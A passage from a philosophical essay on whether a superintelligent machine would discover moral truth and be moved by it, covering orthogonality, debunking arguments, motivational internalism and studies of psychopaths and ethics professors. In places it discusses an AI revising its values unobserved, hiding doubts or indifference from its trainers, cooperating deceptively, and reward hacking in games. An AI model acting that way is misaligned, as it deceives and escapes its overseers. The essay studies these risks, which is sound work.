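1. Some things, such as pleasure, are worth pursuing, and others, such as paperclips, are not.
2. A machine able to take over the world would be good at reasoning in general, including about mathematics and other subjects that nobody can learn by observation.
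3. A mind that good at reasoning would see what is worth pursuing, just as we see that the day of the week doesn't affect how bad a pain is.
4. A fully rational mind pursues what it sees to be worth pursuing.
5. So the machine would give up paperclips for something better, such as pleasure.

People who defend this argument grant that we can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer, but they deny that this makes one likely. They reply that we can also imagine a brilliant mind that is right about everything except evolution, and nobody expects a superintelligence to reject evolution.

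But a creationist's beliefs conflict with the fossils, whereas ignoring ethics would never cause a machine to make a false prediction. Parfit's man doesn't support the third premise either, because if his preference is irrational, he reasons well and still misses something about value. Anyone who insists that a superintelligence couldn't be like him is assuming that great intelligence includes good judgement about what to want, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

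Mathematicians agree about which proofs work, and a computer can check the steps, but moral philosophers have no such check and still disagree about fundamental questions.

The comparison with mathematics may not support a single moral truth. A reader's comment on *Alienation and meta-ethics*, an essay about whether what we ought to do could fail to motivate us, points out that mathematicians study many kinds of objects and choose which to study. Euclid's geometry has parallel lines and some other geometries have none, but mathematicians don't have to decide which geometry is true. If ethics is similar, a machine could learn every truth about what we call "ought" and every truth about some rival notion that favours paperclips. Justin Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) makes the related point that the machine would still have to decide which of the two to act on.

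According to *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, rejecting intuitions is self-defeating, because an argument against them could persuade us only if its premises seemed true. This shows that people have to trust some of what seems true to them, but not all of it. A person can trust her sense that two and two make four and still distrust her hunches about lottery numbers. And how things seem to a machine depends on how people built and trained it.

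### Making judgements cohere

Most moral philosophers compare their judgements about particular cases with general principles and revise whichever seems weaker, hoping to reach what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Suppose a student believes that people should always do whatever produces the most pleasure. She then considers a surgeon who could secretly kill one patient and use his organs to save five. If the killing seems wrong to her, she has to give up the principle, accept the killing, or find some relevant difference between this case and others.

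A machine could do this far more thoroughly than the student, checking a principle against millions of cases. But its conclusions would depend on the judgements it started with. A paperclip machine that began by judging that only paperclips matter could make all its other judgements fit that one.

A machine trained on human writing would start much closer to us, but there may still be no single correct moral conclusion for it to reach. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is only one right way to extend our existing moral practices to questions such as whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People may still want a machine to extend those practices the way humans would, even if they can't say exactly what that way is.

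### Looking inward at pleasure and pain

Some philosophers think we know of at least one good thing more directly. Rawlette (2008) argues in *Normative qualia and a robust moral realism* that goodness and badness are felt qualities of experience. On her view, everything pleasant shares a quality that we can describe accurately only as goodness. A woman who burns her hand doesn't need a theory to know that the pain is bad, because its badness is part of what she feels.

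Sinhababu (2015), in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, reaches a similar conclusion by eliminating the alternatives. Ethical hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only good thing. His argument for it, which he also sets out in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A way of forming beliefs is reliable to the extent that the beliefs it produces are likely to be true.
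2. Introspection, or looking inward to see what an experience is like, reliably produces the belief that pleasure is good.
3. No other way of forming moral beliefs is reliable on its own.
4. So we should keep the belief that pleasure is good, along with whatever follows from it, and give up our other moral beliefs.

Sinhababu supports the third premise by pointing to moral disagreement. Suppose a thousand people consult their intuitions about whether eating meat is wrong, and they divide evenly. Whichever side is right, 500 of them have a mistaken intuition. He thinks disagreement is so widespread that it discredits moral intuition generally, and that making unreliable judgements cohere doesn't make them reliable. He grants that hedonism is counterintuitive.

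But philosophers also disagree about what they find through introspection. Some report that pleasure feels good in the sense that they like it, but find nothing more in it that would give anyone else a reason to promote it. If disagreement counts against intuition, it should count against introspection too, at least on this question.

Carlsmith raises a different problem for philosophers who think the value of pleasure is something beyond the feeling. Even if we are directly acquainted with the feeling, this doesn't acquaint us with the value. Rawlette avoids this problem by saying that goodness just is a felt quality. But someone who has felt that quality only in herself still needs an argument for promoting it in others, which raises Nagel's difficulties with egoists again.

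### A mind that has never felt anything

A machine without experiences couldn't look inward and find that pain is bad. The philosopher David Pearce holds that the scale from agony to bliss is a measure of value built into the world, and that a mind that has never felt anything on that scale is ignorant of something important, however well it plans. He also doubts that digital computers will ever be conscious. On his view, the paperclip machine lacks this knowledge, so it isn't an example of a mind that knows everything and remains indifferent. This defends the link between knowledge and goodness, but it requires accepting that an unfeeling machine could be very powerful yet unable to learn what matters.

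Perhaps a machine that had never felt anything could learn from us that pain is bad. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they learn from others that burns are bad. But they have felt other kinds of distress, which they can compare with pain. The machine could learn that people hate pain and call it bad, but it would have to trust our judgement about value to conclude that pain *is* bad.

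In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives two reasons not to worry too much. The first is that AIs trained on human writing will probably pick up many of our intuitions, and current models already agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. The second is that, if this isn't enough, people could build conscious AIs to do the moral thinking. However, the fact that current models agree about pain is weak evidence of insight, since they learned from the writing of people who hate it. Someone would also have to make a conscious AI suffer to teach it from its own experience that suffering is bad.

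Others doubt that consciousness is needed. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes that we treat an AI as having an ethics of its own if it can work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when they conflict. Lu thinks current language models don't meet this standard, but that a future system might do so without being conscious. Lu compares such a system to AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go with moves that professionals then studied. But people could tell that AlphaGo's strangest moves were good because games of Go have winners, and there is no comparable way to test an equally strange moral principle proposed by a machine.

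Hedonism might also be bad for humans. If pleasure is the only good, people matter because of the pleasure they feel. A machine might be able to use the same materials to make something that feels far more pleasure, which would give it a reason to replace us. Mulgan feared that machines might find a cosmic purpose that leaves people out, and discovering that hedonism is true could have the same result. A hedonist can say that the resulting world would be better, but few of the people facing replacement would agree.

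### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Sharon Street's "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006) challenges all these routes to moral knowledge. She argues that natural selection has deeply influenced what people value. Nearly everyone thinks they have reason to care for their children and return favours, and ancestors who thought so tended to leave more descendants. Charles Darwin suggested that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

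Street asks realists how evolution's influence on our values relates to moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. If they answer that there is no relation, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values were correct. She compares letting evolution shape our values to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.

Or realists might say that selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths. Street thinks this is bad science. Believing there was a lion in the grass helped people survive because lions eat people. But parents who felt they should feed their children had more surviving children whether or not the feeling was correct, so the moral truth adds nothing to the explanation.

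Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things. If so, people can still be wrong about value, for example by overlooking what their own attitudes imply. But a machine with completely different attitudes might not be wrong to make paperclips.

A realist can reply that evolution happened to steer us towards something good. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), Enoch suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. On his view, selection favoured moral beliefs that helped people survive, so many of those beliefs are roughly true, even though our ancestors didn't detect any moral facts. One objection is that this assumes that survival is good, which is one of the beliefs in doubt. Enoch could answer that nobody can defend the senses without relying on them either.

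Even if Enoch is right, his reply gives little reason to think the paperclip machine would discover moral truth. He explains how people could have been lucky in what shaped them, but if a machine's training pushed it towards paperclips, it wouldn't have had the same luck.

Other realists argue that reason lets us discover moral truth. Bentham's Bulldog argues that evolution gave people a general ability to reason rather than particular philosophical beliefs, and that they then used this ability on questions that didn't affect how many children they had. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution discredits our selfish values but not our belief in impartial concern for everyone, which selection is unlikely to have encouraged. If reason can correct instinct in this way, a machine might do it too. But Street can reply that the values people use to criticise one instinct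 may come from another.

### Debunking and the choice of an AI's values

Designers have to give an AI some values, and arguments like Street's make it harder to say which. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain these arguments with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Debunking arguments claim that natural selection gave us our moral beliefs in a similar way, which leaves us without a good reason to hold them.

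Dale and Saad point out that if such an argument succeeded against all human values, a designer couldn't avoid the problem by telling the AI to follow the true morality, whatever it is, because choosing that instruction also requires a value judgement. They consider such sweeping arguments less plausible than arguments against particular values, such as the belief that humans matter more than other animals.

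An AI might also be persuaded by a debunking argument after its designers have given it good values. If it first encountered such arguments after release, it might change its values when nobody was checking. Removing the arguments from its training material probably wouldn't work, since the ideas behind them are scattered throughout human writing. An AI that noticed they were missing might also infer that people were hiding a good reason for it to change. Training it to accept every debunking argument would be worse, and philosophers don't agree on which ones are sound. The AI could even apply such an argument to its own values, since it would know that they came from human trainers, who often influence others in ways that have little to do with truth.

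Dale and Saad recommend that AIs err on the side of changing their values too little, because a mistaken response to debunking arguments could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while a correct one wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe. They suggest a parliament of AIs with different outlooks that can act only when most or all members agree.

In one proposed test, designers would fine-tune (further train) three copies of GPT-4 so that one responds as a utilitarian, another as a believer in strict moral duties and the third as a defender of common sense. The designers would then present fabricated evidence that people think early death is bad only because of evolution. The copies, unaware that the person in the test is imaginary, would vote on whether to kill him in exchange for a slightly larger budget. If killing him required a unanimous vote, one refusal would save him.

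Three copies of one model could share a flaw that their different roles wouldn't remove. Such a parliament would also block good moral discoveries along with bad ones. Dale and Saad accept this drawback because they think people can usually correct a failure to act, though they admit that this isn't true in combat or on a motorway.

### Whether AI could do philosophy well

Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks AIs will probably at least get closer to those answers than humans do. He judges current models to be worse at philosophy than doctoral students but better than most undergraduates.

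He describes two plans for improving them. In one, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the best of these AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This plan relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. In the other, which he credits to Carl Shulman, developers train many AIs to reason in different ways and test them on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and problems in physics. They then put moral questions to the AIs that did best.

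Both plans still face the problem of starting points. Bentham's Bulldog admits that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally skilled philosophers and never agree, and that methods that work in physics may not work in ethics. For example, a preference for simple theories might help a physicist but mislead a moral philosopher. He would trust an answer more if different AIs reached it, but AIs trained on much the same human writing might agree for that reason alone.

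Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects that sufficiently advanced AIs will be *able* to reason about ethics as humans would on reflection. He worries more about whether they will. In one of his examples, a superintelligence might foresee that people would call a plan acceptable if it described the plan one way and manipulative if it described it another way. It then couldn't determine whether the plan was manipulative simply by asking them.

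### Philosophical doubt and obedience

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about how philosophy makes progress, argues that training an AI to serve people could make it a worse philosopher. In a December 2025 post, *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, he reasons as follows:

1. Nobody has settled what values are, so a competent philosopher, human or artificial, should be uncertain.
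2. On some of the views that deserve to be taken seriously, an AI shouldn't always do what people want. If there is an objective morality, for instance, the AI should probably follow it when the two conflict.
3. So a competent AI can't be certain that it is right to serve people.
4. Training that pushes an AI towards complete loyalty will therefore tend to suppress or distort its reasoning about values.

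He suggests several ways this could happen. The AI might become convinced that there is no objective morality, because that view fits most comfortably with doing what people want. It might claim to be uncertain but never apply that uncertainty to its own values. Or it might have doubts and hide them.

The last step is weaker than the others, because training can reward what an AI does without rewarding certainty. A doctor may be unsure why she should keep patients' secrets and still keep them all. Wei Dai plausibly assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can influence its motives, but they needn't override everything else. A reader of the post also suggests dividing the work, so that some systems do philosophy without acting on it and others simply follow instructions.

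Wei Dai says he is still unsure how much weight to give the argument, and he reports no experiments. But if he is right, people should be careful about treating a model's ethical views as discoveries. A model may have learned to deny objective morality, or to affirm human values, because doing so suited its trainers.

### If the truth were helium

Suppose a machine discovered the moral truth, and that truth had nothing to do with anything people care about. In *Alienation and meta-ethics*, Carlsmith (2020) imagines that the highest good turns out to be helium. People study the proof, find no mistake, and understand everything there is to understand, but helium still doesn't appeal to them.

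Carlsmith compares three views of what people ought to do. Externalist realists think moral truth doesn't depend on what we care about, and that someone could understand it fully without being moved by it. Internalist realists agree that it doesn't depend on what we care about, but think that understanding it fully would move us. Internalist anti-realists think that what a person ought to do depends on what she would care about if she understood everything.

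| View | Should people make helium? | Would they want to, if they understood everything? | What should the paperclip machine do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externalist realism | Yes, if that is the truth | Perhaps not | Make helium |
| Internalist realism | Yes, if that is the truth | Yes | Make helium, and it would come to want to |
| Internalist anti-realism | Only if full understanding would make them want to | This is what settles the matter | Make paperclips |

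Externalist realism presumably implies that people who learned that helium is good should try to want it. Carlsmith imagines them making helium because it is their duty, raising their children to like it, or even rewiring their own brains. One reader of the essay, who accepts this kind of realism, says he would regard his indifference as a fault in his motivation and try to fix it. Carlsmith thinks this response is sensible for such a realist, but still finds it strange that someone could understand all of reality and be unable to see what is good about helium.

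An anti-realist of Carlsmith's kind would tell people to pursue whatever they would want after full reflection, such as the survival of their children. If helium would never appeal to them, it isn't something they ought to pursue. The drawback of this view is that the paperclip machine isn't making a mistake either. People can fight it or bargain with it, but they can call it wrong only by their own standards. The same holds for a perfectly consistent machine that wants as much pain as possible.

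Carlsmith says internalist realism appeals to him most, but he doesn't see how learning a fact could reshape a mind's motives whatever that mind cared about before. He thinks the orthogonality thesis is probably correct.

The philosopher Richard Chappell, an externalist realist, replies in *Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* (2021) that we already know enough to reject the view that we should maximize helium. We know that pain is bad and that people matter, and fundamental moral truths couldn't have been otherwise. He thinks this is a better reason than the anti-realist's, since a fool might want nothing but helium even after ideal reflection, and the fool would still be wrong. Chappell does expect the correct theory to contain some surprises. It might, for example, give more weight to helping the worst off than he would ever have accepted.

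The pebble sorters could say with equal confidence that they already know which heaps are correct. Chappell would answer that they are mistaken and we are not, which is a good answer if he is right about what we know. But on that answer, people would have to judge a machine's moral discoveries partly by the values they already have. If a machine reported that helium was the highest good, they could reasonably conclude that something had gone wrong with it. A claim that the suffering of insects matters more than all human happiness would be harder to judge, because it might be an error or the kind of surprise that Chappell says we should be open to.

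## Whether judging an act right brings a motive to do it

Suppose a machine correctly concludes that the suffering of insects matters far more than anyone had thought. It might start protecting insects. An amoralist, which makes moral judgements without being motivated by them, would publish the argument and continue pursuing its other goals. Philosophers disagree about whether such a mind is possible, partly because they disagree about what counts as a moral judgement.

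### How close the connection might be

When somebody says that eating meat is wrong and then cheerfully orders a steak, listeners doubt that she means it. Internalists think this doubt reflects a necessary connection between moral judgement and motive. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011), in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, describe several versions of this view. In the simplest, which Dung calls strong internalism, the judgement always brings a motive, though the motive can be weak or outweighed, as when fear stops a bystander who wants to help.

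Depression is the usual counterexample to the claim that judging an act right always brings a motive to do it. A charity worker who becomes severely depressed may still think she ought to answer her letters but have no motive to do so. Conditional internalists therefore say that judgement brings a motive only in a mind that meets some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. (Michael Cholbi, cited by Björklund and colleagues, doubts that real depressed patients lack moral motivation as this example assumes.) Externalists deny any necessary connection between judgement and motive. They think people usually act on their moral judgements because they also care about others or want to do what is right, and that a mind without such desires could judge correctly and do nothing.

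Imagine a paperclip machine that says it ought to leave a city alone and dismantles it without the slightest reluctance. The main views describe it differently:

| View | When judging "I ought to stop" brings some motive | What the unmoved machine is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong internalism | Always | Not making a moral judgement |
| Conditional internalism (normal mind) | When the mind is psychologically normal | Perhaps judging, if its mind isn't normal |
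| Conditional internalism (rational mind) | When the mind is practically rational | Perhaps judging, but then it is irrational |
| Deferred internalism | Now, or at other times, or in the judge's community | Perhaps judging, if it learned morality from people who care |
| Externalism | When the mind has a suitable desire | Perhaps judging, without the desire |

The condition of normality gives little protection, because the machine dismantles the city whichever way we define a normal mind. If a normal mind is one like a healthy human's, the machine doesn't have one, so internalism implies nothing about its motives. If a normal mind is one that works as its designers intended, the machine may well have one, and then the internalist must conclude that it isn't making moral judgements.

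Rationality looks more promising. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that to judge an act right is to believe that we would want to do it if we were fully rational. If a person believes this but has no desire to do the act, her desires don't fit her own belief. This would restrain the paperclip machine only if all fully rational minds ended up wanting the same things. Otherwise the machine could believe, correctly, that its fully rational self would want even more paperclips. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, written thirty years after the book, Smith says the book was wrong about whether and how reason can criticise what people want for its own sake. He now looks for a better answer in the nature of agency, as Korsgaard and Velleman did.

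Deferred internalism allows that a person can make a moral judgement that no longer moves her. Someone who devoted years to helping the poor may lose interest in everyone but herself and still believe that a life of service is good. Her belief makes sense as a moral judgement because it used to move her. The philosopher Jamie Dreier adds that even a person who was never moved could make moral judgements, if hers were connected to a practice in which such judgements often do move people. Dreier wasn't writing about machines, but a machine trained on human writing seems to meet this condition easily, because it would take its moral vocabulary from people who mostly care about morality. On his view, it might make real moral judgements without ever being moved by them.

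Jon Tresan compares the connection between moral judgement and motive to the one between planets and stars. A planet necessarily orbits a star, but only because people don't call something a planet unless it does, and not because anything in the rock itself keeps it in orbit. Similarly, a belief might count as a moral judgement only when a motive accompanies it, even though the belief doesn't produce the motive. If Tresan is right, a superintelligence could have all of a good person's beliefs without the motive, and we would just need a name other than "moral judgements" for its beliefs about what is right.

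Smith also argues against externalists. Suppose a friend persuades a woman that she has been supporting the wrong party, and she now wants to vote for the other one. An externalist can explain her new motive by saying that she always wanted to do whatever was right. Smith replies that good people care directly about things like honesty and their friends' welfare, and that caring only about doing right, whatever that turns out to be, is a kind of fetish. Many philosophers have rejected this argument. It isn't obviously a fault to want to do the right thing while being unsure what it is. A machine with that desire would turn moral discoveries into good conduct, though someone would have to give it the desire.

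### Häggström's argument and the survey figures

In Dung's restatement, with the steps between the premises filled in, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström's argument that a superintelligence is necessarily moral runs:

1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
2. Minds can know these truths (the denial of moral scepticism).
3. A superintelligence would therefore know them.
4. Necessarily, a mind that sincerely judges that it ought to do something has a motive to do it (strong internalism).
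5. So a superintelligence would have a motive to do whatever morality requires.
6. So it would act morally.

The third step assumes that this particular mind would come to know whatever minds in general can know, even if it has never felt pain and has no interest in the subject. The last step requires the moral motive to outweigh any competing motives. Nick Zangwill describes people who have become more indifferent without losing confidence in their moral beliefs, so even a machine that was certain about morality might have only a weak desire to comply.

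Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, presents moral realism as one of four challenges to Bostrom's view. The others are self-referential contradictions, an objection from physics and the messiness of human motives. He concludes that the criticisms are "far from conclusive" and are mainly a reason for caution about the framework's predictions.

Each premise has respectable support on its own. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics favoured moral realism and, Dung reports, 26 per cent favoured anti-realism. On motivation, 41.18 per cent of them favoured internalism and 44.80 per cent externalism. Philosophers as a whole are similarly divided. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* page reports 41 per cent for internalism, 39 per cent for externalism and 12 per cent undecided among 1,429 respondents. Opinion seems to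 be moving slowly away from internalism. In comparable departments, its share fell from 35 to 30 per cent between 2009 and 2020, while externalism rose from 30 to 33 per cent.

These percentages don't show how many specialists hold both views. If the views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). The totals alone allow anything from about 7 to 41 per cent. Dung thinks it clear that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably below 27 per cent.

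Realists have a good reason to avoid internalism. If moral judgements always bring a motive, and Hume was right that beliefs by themselves never do, then moral judgements seem to be something like desires, and desires can't be knowledge of moral truths. A philosopher who wants to keep all of Häggström's premises has to reject Hume's theory or find another answer to this argument. Tresan's comparison with planets offers one, but accepting it means giving up the idea that knowledge produces the motive. Internalists in the survey also weren't asked which kind of internalism they accept, and those who accept only a conditional version haven't endorsed the premise that Häggström's argument needs.

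### A machine that only seems to judge

Dung grants strong internalism for the sake of argument but denies that it helps. He takes it to be a claim about when someone counts as making a moral judgement, not a prediction about what moral judgements will cause. Strong internalists know that a professor of moral philosophy could give excellent advice, write fine papers on justice and feel no inclination to be just. They say she isn't really judging anything to be just. Perhaps she uses "just" in what R. M. Hare called an "inverted commas" sense, to mean what other people call just, or perhaps she hasn't fully mastered the concept.

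Dung gives the same analysis of a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips. A strong internalist can accept that this might happen, but will add that the machine's remark wasn't a sincere moral judgement. Dung observes that denying the machine's sincerity does nothing to reassure us.

His reply works against anyone who thinks internalism by itself makes a superintelligence safe. It also shows why the third and fourth steps of the argument don't fit together. A superintelligence would presumably know the moral truths in the sense of being able to state and apply them. But strong internalism gives it a motive only if it knows them in a sense that already includes being moved to act. Häggström's argument therefore works only if the first kind of knowledge guarantees the second.

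A Platonist may try to supply that guarantee. She can agree that the unmoved machine isn't making moral judgements and conclude that it doesn't understand something. It can recite that suffering is bad, as a blind person can that ripe tomatoes are red, but it hasn't grasped what makes suffering bad. On her view, a mind that far surpassed human understanding wouldn't have this gap, so a real superintelligence would care. McDowell could say something similar about moral perception.

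This position is consistent, and Dung's reply doesn't refute it. If the Platonist is right, the machine that destroys the city lacks understanding and so isn't the best mind there could be. The practical question is whether that lack of understanding makes the machine any easier to stop.

### Whether the missing understanding would cost it power

Suppose a machine understands morality by the Platonist's standard and always acts on it. Engineers then cut the connection between its moral conclusions and its actions, but change nothing else. It still gives the same answer to every moral question and the same forecast of how people will behave. According to a strong internalist, it no longer makes moral judgements. Yet it seems to have lost only its tendency to be moved by its moral conclusions, which would not help a machine trying to get metal.

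The Platonist can object that the answers wouldn't stay the same for long, because care directs attention. A nurse who stops caring about her patients stops noticing when one of them is frightened, and after a year her judgement is worse. This is plausible about nurses, but other motives can direct attention too. A con man who wants a lonely widow's house may follow her moods more closely than her children do. A machine that had to get past several million people to reach their metal would have a similar reason to study them.

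If people knew that promises never motivated the amoral machine, they would refuse to rely on its promises, and it would lose whatever it could have gained from their cooperation. It could avoid most of this loss by hiding its indifference, or by cooperating for as long as that served its goals, as Bostrom's pi-calculating machine does.

Dung says that critics of Bostrom would have to show that a mind needs particular final goals to have, or learn, particular abilities. He sees some evidence against this in reinforcement learning, where a system can become excellent at earning almost any reward engineers choose. Systems trained on video games often become highly skilled at collecting points without playing as intended, for instance by moving in circles forever.

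Games involve far less than the full range of human affairs, and Dung admits that nobody has shown that a system could learn complex real-world tasks from just any reward. He adds that the reward mustn't be too rare, or the system learns nothing, and that his argument may not apply to systems trained in other ways. So Peter Railton's suggestion that moral learning and other learning depend on each other remains open. Railton relies partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, who are the closest to amoralists that anyone has been able to test.

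### Psychopathic offenders

Dung mentions more encouraging evidence about humans, which he takes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, and most leading researchers soon left Germany and Austria. But the regime dismissed Jewish academics in 1933, so many of them left because they had to. The Nobel Prize-winning physicists Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark had publicly backed Hitler since 1924. Psychologists have tried to make more controlled comparisons.

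Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by shallow emotion, lack of remorse and persistent antisocial behaviour. In a 1995 study, James Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals about moral wrongs, such as a child hitting another child, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people think a teacher's permission would make it acceptable to talk in class but not to hit someone. The psychopaths treated both kinds of act as wrong even with permission, perhaps because they wanted to seem reformed.

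Later studies found less difference. In "Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care" (2010), Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 people with no criminal record. Some dilemmas involved harming someone directly, such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, and others involved doing so from a distance, such as by pulling a switch. All three groups found direct harm less permissible, and the psychopaths' judgements closely resembled those of the other two groups.

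The study supports the first half of that title better than the second, because it measured judgements and not how much anyone cared. The offenders' crimes show that whatever moral motive they had was too weak to stop them, which a strong internalist can accept. The groups were also small. By my calculation, comparing 14 people with 35 is likely to detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is large by the standards of psychology.

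Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) tested Blair's distinction again with 109 prisoners. They told the prisoners in advance how many of the listed acts were moral wrongs, so nobody could look good by condemning everything. A prisoner's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well he sorted the acts, but intelligence and some individual components of psychopathy helped to predict it. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

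This design made it harder to fake virtue, but it also made the results less useful against internalists. The prisoners had to match ratings that other people had already given. An offender could do that perfectly by thinking only about what others call "wrong", which is Hare's inverted-commas sense of the word. However, a machine unmoved by moral judgements would need the same skill to predict other people's.

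These studies count somewhat against strong internalism, which would be false if some psychopaths sincerely judge an act right and feel no motive to do it. They don't affect the conditional version that requires a normal mind, because psychopaths don't have one. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine defend internalism more directly by arguing, as Björklund and colleagues report, that psychopaths' moral statements are too erratic and inconsistent to show a real grasp of moral concepts. But in a 2018 meta-analysis, Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld found that psychopathy is only weakly associated with unusual moral judgements, which makes it harder to claim that psychopaths in general don't understand moral concepts.

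Ordinary speakers don't seem to share the strong internalist's concept either. Shaun Nichols asked people without philosophical training about a psychopath who knows the rules but doesn't care about them, and most said the psychopath understands what morality requires.

### Patients with frontal brain damage

In "Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?" (2003), Adina Roskies drew on published studies of a different group, people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This area, low in the middle of the front of the brain, helps to connect emotion with decisions. The best-known patient, EVR, was a successful accountant until surgeons removed a tumour when he was 35. Afterwards he was still highly intelligent and did well on tests of moral reasoning, but he went bankrupt, couldn't keep a job and divorced twice.

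Patients like EVR also don't show the usual sweat response when they look at disturbing pictures. Roskies took this as a sign that the normal motivation was missing. In her view, these patients make sincere moral judgements and use moral words as they did before the injury, but their judgements don't motivate them.

If she is right, strong internalism is false. Deferred internalism would survive, because EVR cared about morality before his operation, and so would the version that applies only to normal minds. It is less clear whether she is right. Cholbi, and Kennett and Fine, dispute both that the patients have moral beliefs and that they lack moral motives. EVR's troubles look at least as much like bad planning as like indifference to right and wrong, since someone who means well can still go bankrupt. A flat sweat response is also only indirect evidence about whether a patient wants to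 do right.

Later research complicates the claim that the patients' judgements are normal. Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) tested six patients with this damage on dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find and kill a whole group of people. The patients were much more likely than others to approve of killing in these dilemmas, though they judged most other cases normally. The damage seems to have altered some of their judgements about what was right, as well as their motivation to act on them.

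Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two patients who were injured before they were 16 months old. Both grew up to lie and steal without remorse, and both did badly on the tests of moral reasoning that EVR had passed. This suggests that people may need normal emotions to learn morality, even if they can remember it without them. Two cases can't establish that, but if it is true, it supports Railton's idea about how human beings learn. It doesn't follow that a machine would need emotions too, since it could learn from the written judgements of millions of people who had them.

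### Ethics professors

Ethics professors have normal brains and spend their careers thinking about what is right. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 of them, along with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. The questions covered eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, donating blood, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails. For some of these, the researchers could also check what the professors had actually done.

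The final version, which appeared in 2014, reported that ethicists held stricter views on some questions but didn't behave clearly better on any. Meat gave the most striking result:

| Group | Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad | Said they ate it at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Other professors | 19% | 45% |

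Schwitzgebel and Rust found that ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but only eight percentage points less likely to have eaten it the night before, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. They also found that ethicists, other philosophers and professors outside philosophy all answered about 60 per cent of the emails they were sent by researchers posing as students.

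None of this refutes internalism, even in its strong form. Strong internalism claims only that a moral judgement brings some motive, and an ethicist who thinks eating meat is wrong but eats a hamburger may still have felt a slight reluctance. The survey does suggest that this motive is often weaker than appetite and habit. It doesn't show that studying ethics is useless, because people who already struggle to behave well might be more likely to study it.

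Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better than their colleagues on nearly every issue. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists held stricter views and also reported eating less meat, so the American result on meat may not be typical.

### Students who studied the ethics of meat

Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) ran an experiment to study what happens when someone's moral opinion changes, which surveys of professors can't show. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses to read an article on either the ethics of eating meat or giving to charity. Each student could also watch a related video, and then joined a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared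 with 29 per cent of the charity group.

The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students, so they didn't have to rely on what students said they ate. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be full meals, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer later repeated the lesson with 730 students and showed half of them a film with footage of factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and the film had no detectable effect on this. Among the 113 students whose receipts they could obtain, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent, but it didn't fall among 226 students who hadn't taken the lesson.

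These are the most encouraging results for anyone who hopes that moral knowledge improves conduct. A short course of argument and discussion changed what people bought with their own money, and a second experiment had a similar result. But the effect was modest, and most students who bought meat before went on buying it. We also can't tell from the receipts whether students were responding to the arguments, to pictures of animals, or to what they thought their classmates would approve of.

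Internalists can say that the students' new judgements brought new motives. Externalists can say that the students already disliked cruelty or wanted to do what was right, and learned from the lesson how this applied to what they ate. Both explanations fit the receipts equally well. To tell them apart, researchers would need students who were persuaded by the argument but had never cared about animals or about doing right, and a philosophy class may have few such students.

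## Whether a highly intelligent mind would revise its own goals

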